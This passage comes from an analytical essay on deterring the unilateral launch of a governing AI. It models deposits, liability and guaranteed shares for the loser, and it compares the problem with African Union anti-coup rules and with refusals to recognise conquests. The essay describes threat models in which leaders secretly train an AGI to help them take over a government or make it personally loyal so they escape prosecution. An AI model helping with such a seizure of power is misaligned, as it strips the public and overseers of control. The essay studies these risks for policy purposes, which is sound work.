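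Tan accepts that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks deposits would work best against severe but survivable accidents, and that smaller deposits would still help. He worries more that a contender facing the loss of its independence might treat losing its deposit as "a rational price to pay" for dominance. His calculation also favours launchers by counting the winner's whole prize as a gain to society, even if part of that prize is power over the loser.

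### Guaranteeing the loser a share

Tan's second remedy works on the prize instead. If the loser is sure of a share S of an aligned AGI's value, coming second is less frightening. The share that brings the two states to the point where deployment is worthwhile for both of them together is:

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

With π at 80%, D at 100 and I at 20, this is 20/60, or one third.

| Arrangement | A state deploys to avoid coming second once V reaches | Deployment is worth its risks to that state once V reaches |
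|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 25 | 50 |
| Liability of 200, paid only if the AGI is misaligned | 75 | 100 |
| Deposit of 40, lost on any uncertified launch | 75 | 100 |
| Loser receives one third | 75 | 75 |

The last column, calculated from Tan's payoffs, shows an advantage of sharing that he does not mention. A liability or deposit delays deployment, but it also makes deployment worse for the leader, so there is still a range in which a state launches at an expected loss to avoid coming second. Sharing removes that range. It also works better when the danger is extreme. If D is 1,000, the liability has to rise to 2,000, while the loser's share has to rise only to 48% and never has to exceed half.

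At an equal split, no state gains by going first, however valuable AGI becomes. Tan thinks it is sensible to err towards too large a share, because a delay only postpones benefits while ruin is permanent. That difference is large, but smaller than he suggests, because some people would die during a delay from diseases that an aligned AGI would have cured, and their loss is permanent too.

Control of a government is harder to divide than money. A launcher can pay its rival a third of its profits more easily than it can let the rival make a third of its AI's decisions. If the rival is a state, letting it stay independent might be a more useful way to share.

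### A pledge to give away the windfall

The best-known proposal for sharing the proceeds of AI is the windfall clause, which Tan cites. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) propose that AI companies bind themselves to donate much of any profit so large that only a fundamental breakthrough could produce it. The obligation works like an income tax with rising rates. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that.

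In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion, and owes about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. On this scale, a company's total donation would reach Tan's one third only when its profits were about 19% of world output. The money would also go to humanity at large, so a defeated rival would count it as its own share only to the extent that it valued what the donations paid for.

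O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to spread the benefits of AI. They designed the scale so that a company would always gain by earning more, so it still has a reason to win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines whether such a clause could also make a race safer. In the model it builds on, each company trades off speed against safety, and the fastest one wins. The winner takes more care when it has a large lead, and less when it thinks losing would be nearly as bad as a disaster.

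Suppose winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth nothing, and losing is half as bad as a disaster. If the leader is 0.2 ahead on the model's scale of capability, it accepts a 60% chance of disaster to stay in front, so its expected payoff is 0.4. Suppose also that the companies regard giving the prize to good causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. If they all pledge to give away about 71% of the prize, losing becomes so much less bad that the leader can choose complete safety. The pledge raises the leader's payoff to about 0.71, even though it gives most of the prize away.

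Bova and colleagues also find that companies usually still prefer the clause to having none after they learn who is ahead, though the leader would like to weaken it. They conclude that an early clause is credible, but this applies to a company that might back out during the race, not to one that has already won. They acknowledge the concern that a winner might gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings. O'Keefe and colleagues also concede that the clause probably cannot by itself stop a company that deliberately ignores its legal commitments. Bova and colleagues' model also assumes that enough effort makes an AI completely safe, but nobody knows how to achieve that.

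### Agreements made before anyone knows who will win

Timing matters to all these bargains. O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to sign before any of them has a serious prospect of a windfall, partly because the promise is cheap at that stage. For a company with a 1% chance of the $5 trillion profit, they put the expected cost at about $650 million in present value, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. The expected cost would be far higher for a company that thinks it is about to win.

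In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) apply the same idea to states. The United States and China could agree that whichever reached superintelligence first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a state would rather be sure of 20% of the power and resources that superintelligence brings than have a 20% chance of all of them. The total would be so large that a fifth of it could give a country most of what it wants. This reasoning applies less to a government that mainly wants to be stronger than its rival, because a fifth of the power would leave it weaker.

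MacAskill and Moorhouse think such an agreement is possible only while nobody knows who will win, since a state that already has superintelligence has no reason to share it. But Bova and colleagues find that a clause is often easier to agree on once everyone knows who is ahead. Both can be true, because the leader in the companies' race still fears a disaster and needs its rivals to back off, while a state that already has superintelligence needs nothing from its rivals. So the useful period for bargaining may last until shortly before the first launch, but no later.

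Someone would still have to hold the winner to its word, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI might help. Two countries could build automated armies that verifiably could not be used to break the treaty, or have an AI enforce it for both. Yet a state would need to trust such a system before the race ended, and AI capable of enforcing the treaty might not arrive until about the same time as the AI it was meant to restrain.

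### Removing the reason to fight over an AI's values

Some contenders want to win because the winner would decide what the AI cares about. Yudkowsky (2004) tried to remove this incentive in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, where one of his stated aims was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over an AI's starting process. Under his proposal, as described in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would do what most existing people would agree on wanting if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could and understood themselves perfectly.

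The programmers' wishes would get no extra weight, so a launcher would have no more influence over the AI's goals than someone who had never heard of the project. This is the equal split in Tan's model, applied to values instead of money. A fanatic and a liberal who both trusted the process would have no reason to race each other to start it.

They would need a great deal of trust, though. Arbital presents the proposal as something to attempt only with extreme confidence that one can align an AI on complicated targets. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, people's values might also fail to converge, and Yudkowsky considered his essay obsolete almost as soon as he published it. A contender that thought its rival would botch the work would still want to go first. The process also wouldn't supply the consent that Simmons requires, because people haven't agreed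 to something just because they would want it under ideal conditions.

### AIs that turn down power

A launch also fails if the AI refuses to take part. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic instructs them not to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Claude is supposed to consider whether those seeking power are using a fair process, whether courts or elections can still check them, and whether they are acting openly. The directors of the laboratory described in the opening would do badly on all three. Anthropic also wants Claude to be willing to refuse power that nobody should grant it.

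MacAskill and Moorhouse favour refusals of this kind, even when a power grab would be legal. They add that governments could make AI treaties more easily if outsiders could verify that a model followed its published rules.

A company that can train an AI to refuse to help with a takeover can also train it to comply. Written rules don't guarantee behaviour either, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects that for some months only a few teams and their leaders will know about the first AGI. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he points out that those leaders could train and instruct it to help them take over the US government. He proposes that companies publish their safety arguments and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model they use internally. Those researchers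 could also check whether a model still refused to help with a takeover. A launcher that removed the refusal would then be breaking a public commitment while other people could still stop the launch.

### Launchers who expect to stand trial

Kokotajlo also gives a reason to worry about penalties. He hopes that people in charge of an aligned AGI would return power democratically, but they might fear a backlash and a trial for their earlier reckless decisions, and so might ask their AIs how to avoid this. The leaders in his account have not yet seized power, and directors who had already taken over a country would have more to fear.

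The threat of trial could change what kind of AI a launcher builds. A steward would probably let the courts try its launchers, and they could foresee that. A launcher who expected prison would have a reason to make the AI personally loyal instead, sacrificing the quality that was supposed to justify its rule. Prosecution may not be possible anyway. Kokotajlo expects any such project to bring in the White House, because a President who shares the secret will treat a whistleblower as a traitor. Some of the people who would normally decide whether to prosecute could then be among the launchers.

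Human rulers responsible for atrocities could once expect to retire abroad when they were losing power. That became less safe after 1998, when British police arrested the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet in London and states adopted the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. In *The Justice Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Krcmaric finds that exile then lost its appeal for such leaders, and that they fight longer civil wars because they have no good way out. Charles Taylor of Liberia accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003 but was in custody three years later, and a UN-backed court sentenced him to 50 years in prison. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, wanted by the International Criminal Court, fought on in 2011 until rebels killed him.

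Krcmaric also finds that the threat of prosecution deters some leaders from committing atrocities, so both sides of the argument about launchers can cite him. His evidence is observational, and much else changed in world politics around the same time. The case for deterrence is also weaker when the ruler is an AI, because a dictator who fears prosecution may prolong a war by years, but a director with a loyal superintelligence might never have to give up power.

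One response is to offer the directors a way out. Suppose holding on to power is worth 30 to them, and the public promises immunity and a comfortable retirement, together worth 35, if they hand it over within a month. They would accept, and the launch threshold would fall from 77% to about 74%. The public would get its government back, but deterrence would be slightly weaker. Even if the public had sworn not to offer such a deal, it would probably be tempted to do so after a launch, and launchers would expect that.

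Forfeiting a deposit avoids part of this problem. Once the custodian has kept the money, the directors can't recover it by staying in power, so the loss gives them no extra reason to stay. The threat of prison does give them a reason, because they can avoid it for as long as they rule. This suggests taking as much as possible from launchers before or at launch, and reserving prison for those who refuse to leave.

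### Launchers who want nothing for themselves

A launcher who cares only about the result may accept any personal penalty. Suppose an idealist values a good outcome for the world at 1,000 and a catastrophe at −1,000. She launches if she thinks success is more likely than not. If she expects to go to prison after a success, and values that at −50, the chance of success she requires rises from 50% to about 51%. Losing her fortune would make just as little difference, unless she had planned to spend it on something she thought more valuable than the launch.

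Tan's saviour premium makes this worse. In the race with the 80% chance of alignment, suppose a state believes its rival has only a 60% chance. Without a penalty, it would then launch first even if a working AGI were worth nothing to it. The liability needed to bring its threshold back to 75 rises from 200 to 300, and the liability works only if the state cares about the money.

Penalties would still change who launches. They would discourage people who wanted power or wealth and leave those willing to suffer for their beliefs. Some of these people would be admirable and careful, but the unilateralist's curse would still apply to them.

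An idealist might respond more to a penalty on the project. The public could keep the AI but let a lawfully chosen body reset its goals after any unauthorised launch. Someone who wanted to spread a particular creed would then gain nothing by launching first, provided the AI allowed the change. The reset would not deter someone who wanted only a good ruler and did not mind who chose its goals.

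## Whether refused recognition has deterred coups

No state has pledged to refuse recognition to a governing AI, but African governments have had a similar pledge for coup governments since 2000. Coup attempts became much rarer over the next decade and a half, then surged in 2020 and 2021. By then, several generals had gained acceptance by holding elections and winning them.

### What African governments promised

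In 1997 leaders of the Organization of African Unity (OAU), the forerunner of the African Union, met in Harare while Nigerian forces were bombarding a new junta in Sierra Leone. Zimbabwe's president, Robert Mugabe, said coup plotters would "find it more difficult to get recognition from us".

The Organization of African Unity's *Lome Declaration* (2000) set out a procedure for refusing to recognise coups. When soldiers overthrow a democratically elected government, the organisation's leaders immediately condemn the coup and warn that the organisation will "under no circumstances" tolerate or recognise it. The new rulers then have up to six months to restore constitutional order, and meanwhile their country loses its place in the organisation's decision-making bodies. If they still refuse, members can deny them visas, limit official contacts and restrict trade, while taking care that ordinary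 citizens don't suffer too much. The same procedure applies to takeovers by mercenaries or rebels, and to governments that lose an election and won't leave.

The declaration left a large gap, because it let a general who had seized power stand in the election that ended his country's suspension. The African Union closed that gap with the *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance*, which it adopted in 2007 and which took effect in 2012. The charter bars people who overthrow a government from standing in the elections held to restore democracy and from holding any responsible post in the state's political institutions. It also requires member states to prosecute or extradite them, and allows a Union court to try them. This is close to the middle view about a governing AI, since the country can return to good standing but the people who seized power can't keep it.

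The Charter has three weaknesses. It binds only states that have ratified it. It requires the Union's Peace and Security Council to lift sanctions "once the situation that led to the suspension is resolved", without defining what counts as resolved. Its clause on coups, like the one agreed in Lomé, covers only coups against democratically elected governments, so an officer who overthrows a dictator can argue that the ban doesn't apply to him. Pogge's proposed amendments go further and would bar any unconstitutional government from borrowing or selling property in the country's name.

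### How far coup attempts fell

The main statistical study is Powell, Lasley and Schiel's *Combating Coups d'état in Africa, 1950–2014* (2016). They asked whether the prospect of African Union sanctions deterred plotters, taking into account how many democracies surrounded each country. They found a marked decline in coup activity, larger than the one after the end of the Cold War.

In a later review for ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution institute, Jonathan Powell, Abigail Reynolds and Mwita Chacha report that coup attempts fell by nearly 60% from the level before the African Union existed, and by nearly 50% from the level between the end of the Cold War and the Union's creation. They also cite a study of the years 1952 to 2012 by Issaka Souaré, who found that the Union suspended every regime that took power in a coup between 2004 and 2012. Half of those juntas were later forced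 out.

Losing power is a much bigger threat to a plotter than losing a seat at summits. In the earlier example of a launcher with no rival, the launch threshold was 67% if people accepted the AI and 77% if they refused. Suppose instead that everyone accepts successful launchers, but half of them soon lose power and get nothing. Success is then worth 25 on average, and the threshold rises to 80%. However, Souaré's figure doesn't show that suspension brought the juntas down, and it rests on few cases, since Africa had only 21 successful coups from 2002 to 2021.

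### What else changed

When the African Union was founded, many other changes were making coups less attractive. Many countries had opened up their politics during the 1990s, and foreign donors and regional bodies such as the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) had begun to punish coups. The Union covered almost the whole continent from the start, so researchers have no good comparison group of African countries outside it during the same years.

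The choice of baseline also makes the Union's record look somewhat better. Coup attempts spiked just after the Cold War, when governments lost foreign patrons, cut their budgets and faced sudden pressure to democratise. Some of the later fall could have been the end of that spike.

ACCORD's figures for successful coups show a different pattern from its figures for attempts. Africa had 67 successful coups during the Cold War (about 2.2 a year, counting from 1960), 16 from 1990 to 2001 (1.3 a year), and 21 from 2002 to 2021 (just over 1 a year). Most of the fall therefore came before the African Union existed. Leaving out 2021, an unusually bad year, only lowers the last rate to about 0.9.

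Coup attempts may have fallen further than successful coups because a penalty for taking power discourages officers with a middling chance of winning more than those who are nearly sure of it. The periods the figures cover may not match exactly, so this is only a possible explanation. If it is right, a pledge to refuse recognition to governing AIs would do least to restrain the launcher with the strongest AI.

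Powell, Lasley and Schiel ran one test that might have separated the effect of threatened sanctions from other causes. If sanctions deter plotters, the Union should have deterred fewer of them in countries where it had little leverage. They found no such difference. This could mean that the Union's disapproval works even on officers who don't need anything from its members, or that something other than sanctions caused the fall in coups.

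### Coup leaders who became presidents

The Union most often gave way after it had suspended a country, when the junta's leader stood for election. General Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz seized power in Mauritania in 2008. The Union suspended the country and later added sanctions, then accepted him as its democratically elected president in 2009. This broke no rule then in force, because the ban on coup leaders standing for election took effect only in 2012. In Egypt, General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi removed the president in 2013 and won an election the following year. The Union had called his takeover a coup but still readmitted Egypt, which violated the Charter, according to ACCORD's review.

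Elsewhere the African Union avoided punishing a coup by declining to treat it as one. In 2017 the Zimbabwean army forced out Robert Mugabe, who had himself promised coup plotters a hard time, and the Union and southern African governments accepted his departure as a resignation.

The clearest sign of a change is the African Union's response to Chad in 2021, because Togo had faced almost the same situation in 2005. Togo's ruler died after 36 years in power, and the army installed his son, Faure Gnassingbé, instead of the official named in the constitution. The Union suspended Togo, ECOWAS froze the coup leaders' assets and banned them from travelling, and the United States stopped military aid. Gnassingbé stepped down within weeks, but he won an election that April and stayed in power for many years. In April 2021 Chad's president died in battle, and the army there also installed his son,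 Mahamat Déby. This time the Union would not call it a coup and did not suspend the country. Déby won a presidential election in May 2024.

In April 2025 the African Union readmitted Gabon after General Brice Oligui Nguema, who had taken power in 2023, won the presidency. It later readmitted Guinea as well. Mamady Doumbouya had overthrown Guinea's first freely elected president on 5 September 2021, and the Union had suspended the country five days later. He banned protests, and the authorities arrested opponents, tried them or drove them into exile. In December 2025 he won a presidential election with 86.7% of the vote. Vanguard's *African Union says lifting sanctions against Guinea* (2026) reports that the Union's Peace and Security Council congratulated him and called the election a success.

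Guinee360's *Union africaine : la Guinée sort de l’isolement après quatre ans de suspension* (2026) reports that the Council based its decision of 22 January 2026 on Article 26 of the Charter, which covers lifting sanctions. Article 25 of the same Charter should have kept Doumbouya off the ballot. The Council in effect treated the situation Doumbouya had caused as resolved because he won an election.

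A plotter who studied Guinea could conclude that refusal only delays acceptance, because Guinea's suspension ended after about four years and four months. If a launcher discounts the future at 7% a year, acceptance after that delay is worth about 15 instead of 20, which raises the launch threshold only from 67% to 69%.

Refusal has lasted longer in Sudan, whose army took full power in October 2021. In February 2026 the Peace and Security Council declined to lift Sudan's suspension, according to sources quoted in Pan-African News Wire's *African Peace and Security Council Declines to Lift Sudan’s AU Suspension* (2026). Egypt and Algeria kept working to end the suspension, and Egypt's foreign minister chaired the meeting. Egypt's president came to office through a coup that the Union forgave, so a government that had benefited from leniency was helping to decide whether to grant it to another.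 Something similar could happen if a country ruled by a recognised AI had a vote on whether to recognise the next one.

Sudan's government evidently cares about its suspension from the African Union. In allAfrica's *Foreign Minister*, Sudan's foreign minister describes repeated attempts to have the Union reverse it, including an appeal to the Union's chairman, the president of Burundi. But the suspension hasn't made the generals give up power. Sudan is also in a civil war, which makes it easier to refuse recognition there than in a calm country with a popular ruler.

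Guinea-Bissau's junta took power on 26 November 2025, the day before officials were due to publish provisional election results, and promised a new vote for December 2026. It has since held a referendum that strengthened the presidency. On the first anniversary of the coup, the junta moved the election to November 2028, citing a lack of money and equipment, according to Africanews' *Bissau : les élections présidentielle et législatives fixées à novembre 2028* (2026). The African Union had already suspended the country, and the head of its Commission could do little more than urge the junta to "reconsider" the date, as allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026) reports. If the junta keeps to the new date, it will have ruled for three years before the vote.

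### Whether leniency brought the coups back

Before the recent wave of coups, Oisín Tansey, a political scientist at King's College London, concluded that rules against coups had not fully delivered what they promised. In *The Fading of the Anti-Coup Norm* (2017), he described how these rules had spread through international law and organisations since the early 1990s, including rules that coup leaders should have no part in later politics.

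Coups resumed three and a half years later, when soldiers seized power in Mali in August 2020. Soldiers seized power there again in May 2021, and in Chad, Guinea and Sudan the same year. Africa had more successful coups in 2021 than in any year since 1999, and more attempts than in any year since 1991. The ACCORD review blames part of this on the weak response to earlier coups. It accepts that such responses may have little to do with the cause of any particular coup, but argues that future plotters take cues from them.

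The timing only partly supports the claim that leniency encourages coups. The African Union had already accepted the coup leaders of Mauritania and Egypt when Africa entered its longest period without a coup since decolonisation. By September 2017, nobody had attempted one for two years. If leniency does encourage plotters, it must work slowly, perhaps after several examples have convinced officers that the Union will not keep its pledge.

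Firmness didn't reliably prevent coups either. The Union suspended Guinea on 10 September 2021. Eleven days later, plotters in Sudan attempted a coup, and the following month the Sudanese army succeeded. An officer considering a coup in those weeks would have seen the Union punish one junta promptly but excuse Chad that spring, so these events don't show whether consistent firmness would have worked.

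Other explanations fit at least some of the coups better. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that a divided Security Council and the strain of the pandemic had left some military leaders feeling they had "total impunity". In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, armies were losing to jihadist groups. Héni Nsaibia, an analyst at a conflict-monitoring organisation, says in Boston 25 News' *Niger's security forces battle mutinous soldiers in the capital* that worsening insecurity drove the region's coups. He thinks it is now causing unrest in the armies that carried them out.

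Soldiers attacked the main airport and other sites in Niger's capital on 29 August 2026. General Abdourahamane Tchiani had ruled the country since overthrowing the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, in 2023. Salah Ben Hammou calls the attack the junta's greatest challenge since that coup in allAfrica's *Le coup d'État manqué au pays rappelle aux dirigeants militaires leurs promesses* (2026). Analysts disagreed about whether the soldiers wanted to take power or only to destabilise the government, according to Legit.ng's *Recent Nigerien Coup Attempt*.

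After a foiled mutiny in Niger, the head of the African Union's Commission condemned any attempt to seize power by force, according to New Vision's *AU condemns foiled mutiny in Niger* (2026). The ruler who benefited had himself taken power in a coup, and Bazoum, the president he overthrew, was still in detention. The Union had a good reason to object, because welcoming a coup against a junta would invite more coups. But a rule against seizing power also protects whoever seized it last, unless other governments keep pressing him to leave.

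Elected presidents who break the rules give plotters another excuse. The Charter makes it an offence to change the constitution to avoid a democratic transfer of power, but the Union has reacted less firmly to presidents who overstay than to soldiers who remove them. The ACCORD review argues that Mali's 2020 coup would probably not have happened if the Union had acted against the president's attempt to prolong his rule, though this is a guess. Still, citizens may not care much about a pledge against launchers if it ignores an elected government that uses AI to make itself impossible to remove.

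### Coups that led to democracy

Some coups have also turned out well. A growing number of studies suggest that a coup against a dictator can roughly double the chance of a democratic transition. According to ACCORD's review, even one sceptical assessment found that such transitions followed about 40% of coups since the Cold War. These findings don't show that the coups produced the democracy, since a dictatorship weak enough to fall to a coup might have fallen to protesters instead. But they make it hard to defend a rule against ever accepting anything that begins with a coup.

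The same studies attribute the transitions largely to foreign pressure. Officers are more willing to give up power when they are penalized for keeping it, and they have less reason to leave if their country will remain isolated anyway. So promising to lift sanctions helps persuade them to leave. This supports the case for offering a governing AI recognition in return for reforms.

It is hard to decide what should earn readmission. Barring the coup leader from an election gives power back to somebody else, but if he can organise the vote and win it, he keeps power and gains a title. The Charter already bars coup leaders from standing, and Eurasia Review's *Africa* reports that some experts still want governments to do so. The ban is hard to enforce because the coup leader usually controls the police and the ballot.

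### Sanctions that make another coup more likely

Refusing to recognize a ruler can also encourage another coup to remove that ruler. In *Western Sanctions and Coups d'État* (2024), Pascal Langer of Trier University compared the risk of a coup in countries that were under sanctions from the United States or European Union countries the year before with the risk in countries that weren't. He studied 156 countries from 1972 to 2013 and counted sanctions of every kind, including those meant to promote democracy, protect human rights, end wars or fight terrorism. His data include 183 coups, failed ones among them, in 5,219 country-years, so the average risk was about 3.5% a year.

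Langer assumes that a plotter makes the same calculation as the launcher with no rival. A pledge not to recognize coup governments lowers the benefit of a successful coup. But sanctions on a ruler already in office can raise a coup's chance of success, because they leave him with less money to keep the army loyal. For example, an officer who needs a 67% chance of success will wait if he thinks he has 60%, but he will act if sanctions leave the president unable to pay his guards and raise the officer's chances to 70%.

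Langer's estimates, in percentage points of added risk per year, depend heavily on the period and on what he controls for:

| Countries and years | All coups | Successful coups |
|---|---|---|
| All, 1972–2013, without political controls | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| All, 1972–2013, with political controls | 0.4 (not significant) | 1.1 (weakly significant) |
| All, 1992–2013, with political controls | 1.7 | 2.1 |
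| Non-democracies, 1992–2013, with political controls | 3.6 | 4.1 |

The political controls include civil war, human rights abuses and how democratic a country is. These could cause both sanctions and coups, so leaving them out probably exaggerates the effect of sanctions. But Langer points out that including them could hide some of the effect, if such troubles lead to coups partly by bringing on sanctions. He found no effect before 1992. After that, the results are strongest in non-democracies. They also suggest that regimes built around a single ruler are especially vulnerable, which makes sense if such a ruler stays in power by paying supporters. But the estimate for all coups also loses significance when Langer leaves out single-party regimes, so we can't tell from the data which dictatorships are most at risk.

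Countries under sanctions might have been heading for a coup anyway. Langer found no significant rise in coup risk in the three years before sanctions began, which is some evidence against this, but a crisis could still have caused both the sanctions and the coup within a year or two. He couldn't learn much about UN sanctions because only five coups in his data followed them.

None of this contradicts the finding that the Union's threats deterred plotters. Langer measured sanctions on governments already in power, whatever those governments had done, whereas the Union's pledge warns people who haven't yet acted. A government could be right to make the threat even if carrying it out leads to another coup. If sanctions weakened a governing AI's hold on a country, a rival laboratory might see a chance to replace it with its own AI. States that refuse to recognise an AI would therefore need to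 make clear that they would also refuse any unauthorised successor.

### From juntas to a governing AI

The way governments evaded their own rule applies most directly to AI. They accepted that Mugabe had resigned, and they were reluctant to call the Chadian army's choice of a new president a coup. A laboratory could similarly arrange for a frightened prime minister to resign and for a loyal deputy to appoint the AI as an adviser and always follow its advice. Foreign governments that wanted to trade with the AI would then have a legal justification for accepting it. A panel like Pogge's could reject that justification only if it were more independent than the Peace and Security Council, whose members are governments with allies to protect.

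The African record probably understates how tempting it would be to accept a steward. Average growth in sub-Saharan countries falls from nearly 4% before a coup to about 1% after it, and income per person goes from growing by 1.3% to shrinking by 1.5%, according to Giovanni Carbone and Alessandro Pellegata in Eurasia Review's *Africa*. Some of that slump may come from the crises that led to the coups. Either way, the African Union gave in to rulers whose countries had mostly done badly under them, and it would face far more pressure to accept a ruler that had doubled wages and cured malaria.

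Juntas also need loans, aid and somewhere to sell their minerals, and Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger turned to Russia for help against jihadists. Foreign governments can withhold these things, although Russia's help shows that another patron can supply them. If the African Union deterred plotters regardless of its leverage, as one reading of Powell, Lasley and Schiel suggests, a pledge to refuse recognition might influence even a launcher that expected to need little from other governments. But an AI that could run an army and an economy by itself would depend on other people less than any African officer has.

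A junta can also fall, as about half of those from 2004 to 2012 did. Anyone confident that nobody could remove their governing AI would have little reason to worry about that, so only refused recognition would be left to deter them from launching it.

Coups also happen often enough for governments to build a reputation for carrying out their threats. Africa has had more than 200 attempts since 1950, so governments that punish one junta can expect others to notice. The first launch of a governing AI might be the only one, and there would be no earlier case of the world refusing to recognize a launcher. A laboratory could only judge whether governments keep such promises by how they treat human usurpers, and the African Union congratulated one of them, Doumbouya, in January 2026.

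## Whether refusals have held against annexed land and new nuclear arsenals

The African Union kept Guinea suspended for a little over four years. Governments have refused to recognise some conquests for far longer. The United States never recognised the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which lasted from 1940 until the three countries regained their independence in 1991. The refusal to accept India's nuclear weapons held up less well. In 1998 the UN Security Council declared that India could not have the status of a nuclear-weapon state, but ten years later the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to sell to it.

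### Manchuria and the Stimson doctrine

Until the First World War, the winner of a war could usually keep what it took. *Denying the Spoils of War* (O'Mahoney, 2018) recounts that other powers respected the new border when Germany took most of Alsace-Lorraine from France in 1871. The opposite rule took shape after Japan invaded Manchuria, in northern China, in 1931. In January 1932 the US Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, told Japan and China that the United States would not recognise any settlement reached by breaching the Kellogg-Briand Pact, the 1928 treaty in which states had renounced war as a way of settling disputes. That March the League of Nations declared that its members must also refuse recognition.

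Japan still turned Manchuria into a puppet state, Manchukuo, with China's former emperor on the throne, and left the League after the League condemned the invasion, according to EBSCO's *Stimson Doctrine*. The US State Department's Office of the Historian calls the doctrine "incredibly ineffectual" and notes that few people wanted economic sanctions during the Depression. Most states never recognised Manchukuo, but it survived until Japan lost the Second World War.

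The refusal may still have changed what Japan could gain from its victory. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, compares the invasion with Japan's defeat of China in 1895. That war ended in a peace treaty that gave Japan Taiwan and a large payment in silver. Russia, Germany and France made Japan return one piece of the mainland, but only because they wanted to expand there themselves. In 1932 Japan and China signed an armistice but no peace treaty. O'Mahoney argues that this is because a treaty is of little use to the winner if other states won't honour it. More than 70% of wars between states ended with a peace treaty before 1950, and only 15% have since. Winners have often kept the land without a treaty, and a launcher who expected refusal might similarly rule without seeking approval.

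Governments stopped refusing recognition sooner in the case of Ethiopia. The League imposed economic sanctions on Italy for invading it in 1935, yet within a few years almost every state had recognised the conquest. O'Mahoney thinks they were abandoning collective security altogether in favour of appeasement. Britain withdrew its recognition in July 1940, a few weeks after Italy declared war on it. The legal historians Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro found that nearly all unrecognised transfers of territory between 1929 and 1949 were later undone, but much of that happened because Germany, Italy and Japan were defeated.

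O'Mahoney doubts that governments refuse recognition mainly to reverse a conquest. If nobody will fight over a broken rule, people may start to wonder whether it is still a rule. Governments that jointly refuse recognition assure them that it is, which makes it easier to act together next time. According to *Denying the Spoils of War*, by the end the League justified its refusal to recognise Manchukuo only as upholding "the principles of peace and right".

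### Fifty-one years of refusal over the Baltic states

The Soviet Union occupied Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in June 1940 and annexed them in August. The United States froze their assets before Moscow could claim them, and Sumner Welles, the acting Secretary of State, publicly condemned the takeover. Baltic diplomats stayed at their posts in America, and the frozen money helped pay for their offices. Ernst Jaakson, who worked at Estonia's consulate in New York in 1940, became the country's ambassador in Washington in 1991.

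The United States gave up very little by refusing to recognise the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states. It still recognised the Soviet government, sold it grain and signed arms-control treaties with it. The Cold War also made it easy to keep refusing. O'Mahoney mentions the case only in passing, as an example of American disapproval of communist governments. States with other interests were less firm. Sweden, a neighbour that wanted Soviet trade, accepted the annexation early and gave the Soviet Union gold that Baltic central banks had stored in Sweden. Australia recognised the annexation in 1974, then reversed its decision after a change of government the following year.

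The Baltic states regained independence through their own protest movements and the Soviet collapse, not through the refusal. But the refusal helped once independence became possible. Baltic leaders could say they were restoring states that had never lawfully ceased to exist, and Western governments could resume relations without deciding whether to recognise a breakaway region.

States can keep up an undemanding refusal like this for fifty years, but it would do little to deter a launcher. Suppose states traded with a governing AI and denied only its legal title, and that this cut the value of acceptance from 20, as in the earlier example, to 16. The launch threshold would rise only from 67% to about 68%.

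### Goa and other conquests that states accepted

Portugal had governed Goa, on India's west coast, for 451 years when Indian forces invaded on 18 December 1961. The fighting lasted two days. Western governments deplored the use of force, while the Soviet bloc, the Arab states and several former colonies supported India. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on India to withdraw. Another resolution, which would have rejected Portugal's complaint, also failed.

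India kept Goa, and the dispute soon faded. Many governments thought colonialism was so bad that using force to end it was tolerable. After its 1974 revolution, Portugal recognised India's sovereignty over Goa.

O'Mahoney identifies 21 cases between 1932 and 2014 in which states considered refusing to recognise gains made by force. They refused persistently in ten. In eight of the other eleven, he thinks governments could not agree that the act was aggression. Some territories had uncertain owners, and some had never clearly been separate states. In other cases, such as Goa, governments thought the invader had a good cause.

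A steward's supporters could also cite a good cause, calling the launch a liberation if the old government had been corrupt or was failing to control an epidemic. Bangladesh suggests how they might win that argument. Most states condemned India's invasion of East Pakistan in 1971 but later recognised Bangladesh, which had an elected administration. India had also withdrawn its troops quickly to show that the new country was not its puppet. A laboratory that kept its AI in charge could not offer the same reassurance.

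Hyderabad is a more worrying precedent. India invaded this princely state in 1948, and its ruler, the Nizam, complained to the United Nations. After his defeat he withdrew the complaint and said that nobody had coerced him. Other governments accepted his word, although he was by then under India's control. Members of a deposed parliament might make a similar statement about a governing AI, and foreign governments that wanted to trade with it would have a strong incentive to believe them.

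### Taking land in small pieces

Whether the rule against conquest deters anyone is a separate question from whether governments keep refusing to accept conquests afterwards. Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, has counted attempts to seize territory since 1918. Many were faits accomplis, in which a state takes something limited and expects its victim to give it up rather than fight. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reports that he found 112 of these between 1918 and 2016. His newer book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempted conquests up to 2024, according to the bookseller Sanctum Books.

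Attempts to swallow whole countries became very rare after 1945, with Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and Russia's of Ukraine as notorious exceptions. Small seizures continued. Altman's figures, as O'Mahoney relays them, show how the targets changed:

| Share of conquest attempts | Before 1980 | After 1980 |
|---|---|---|
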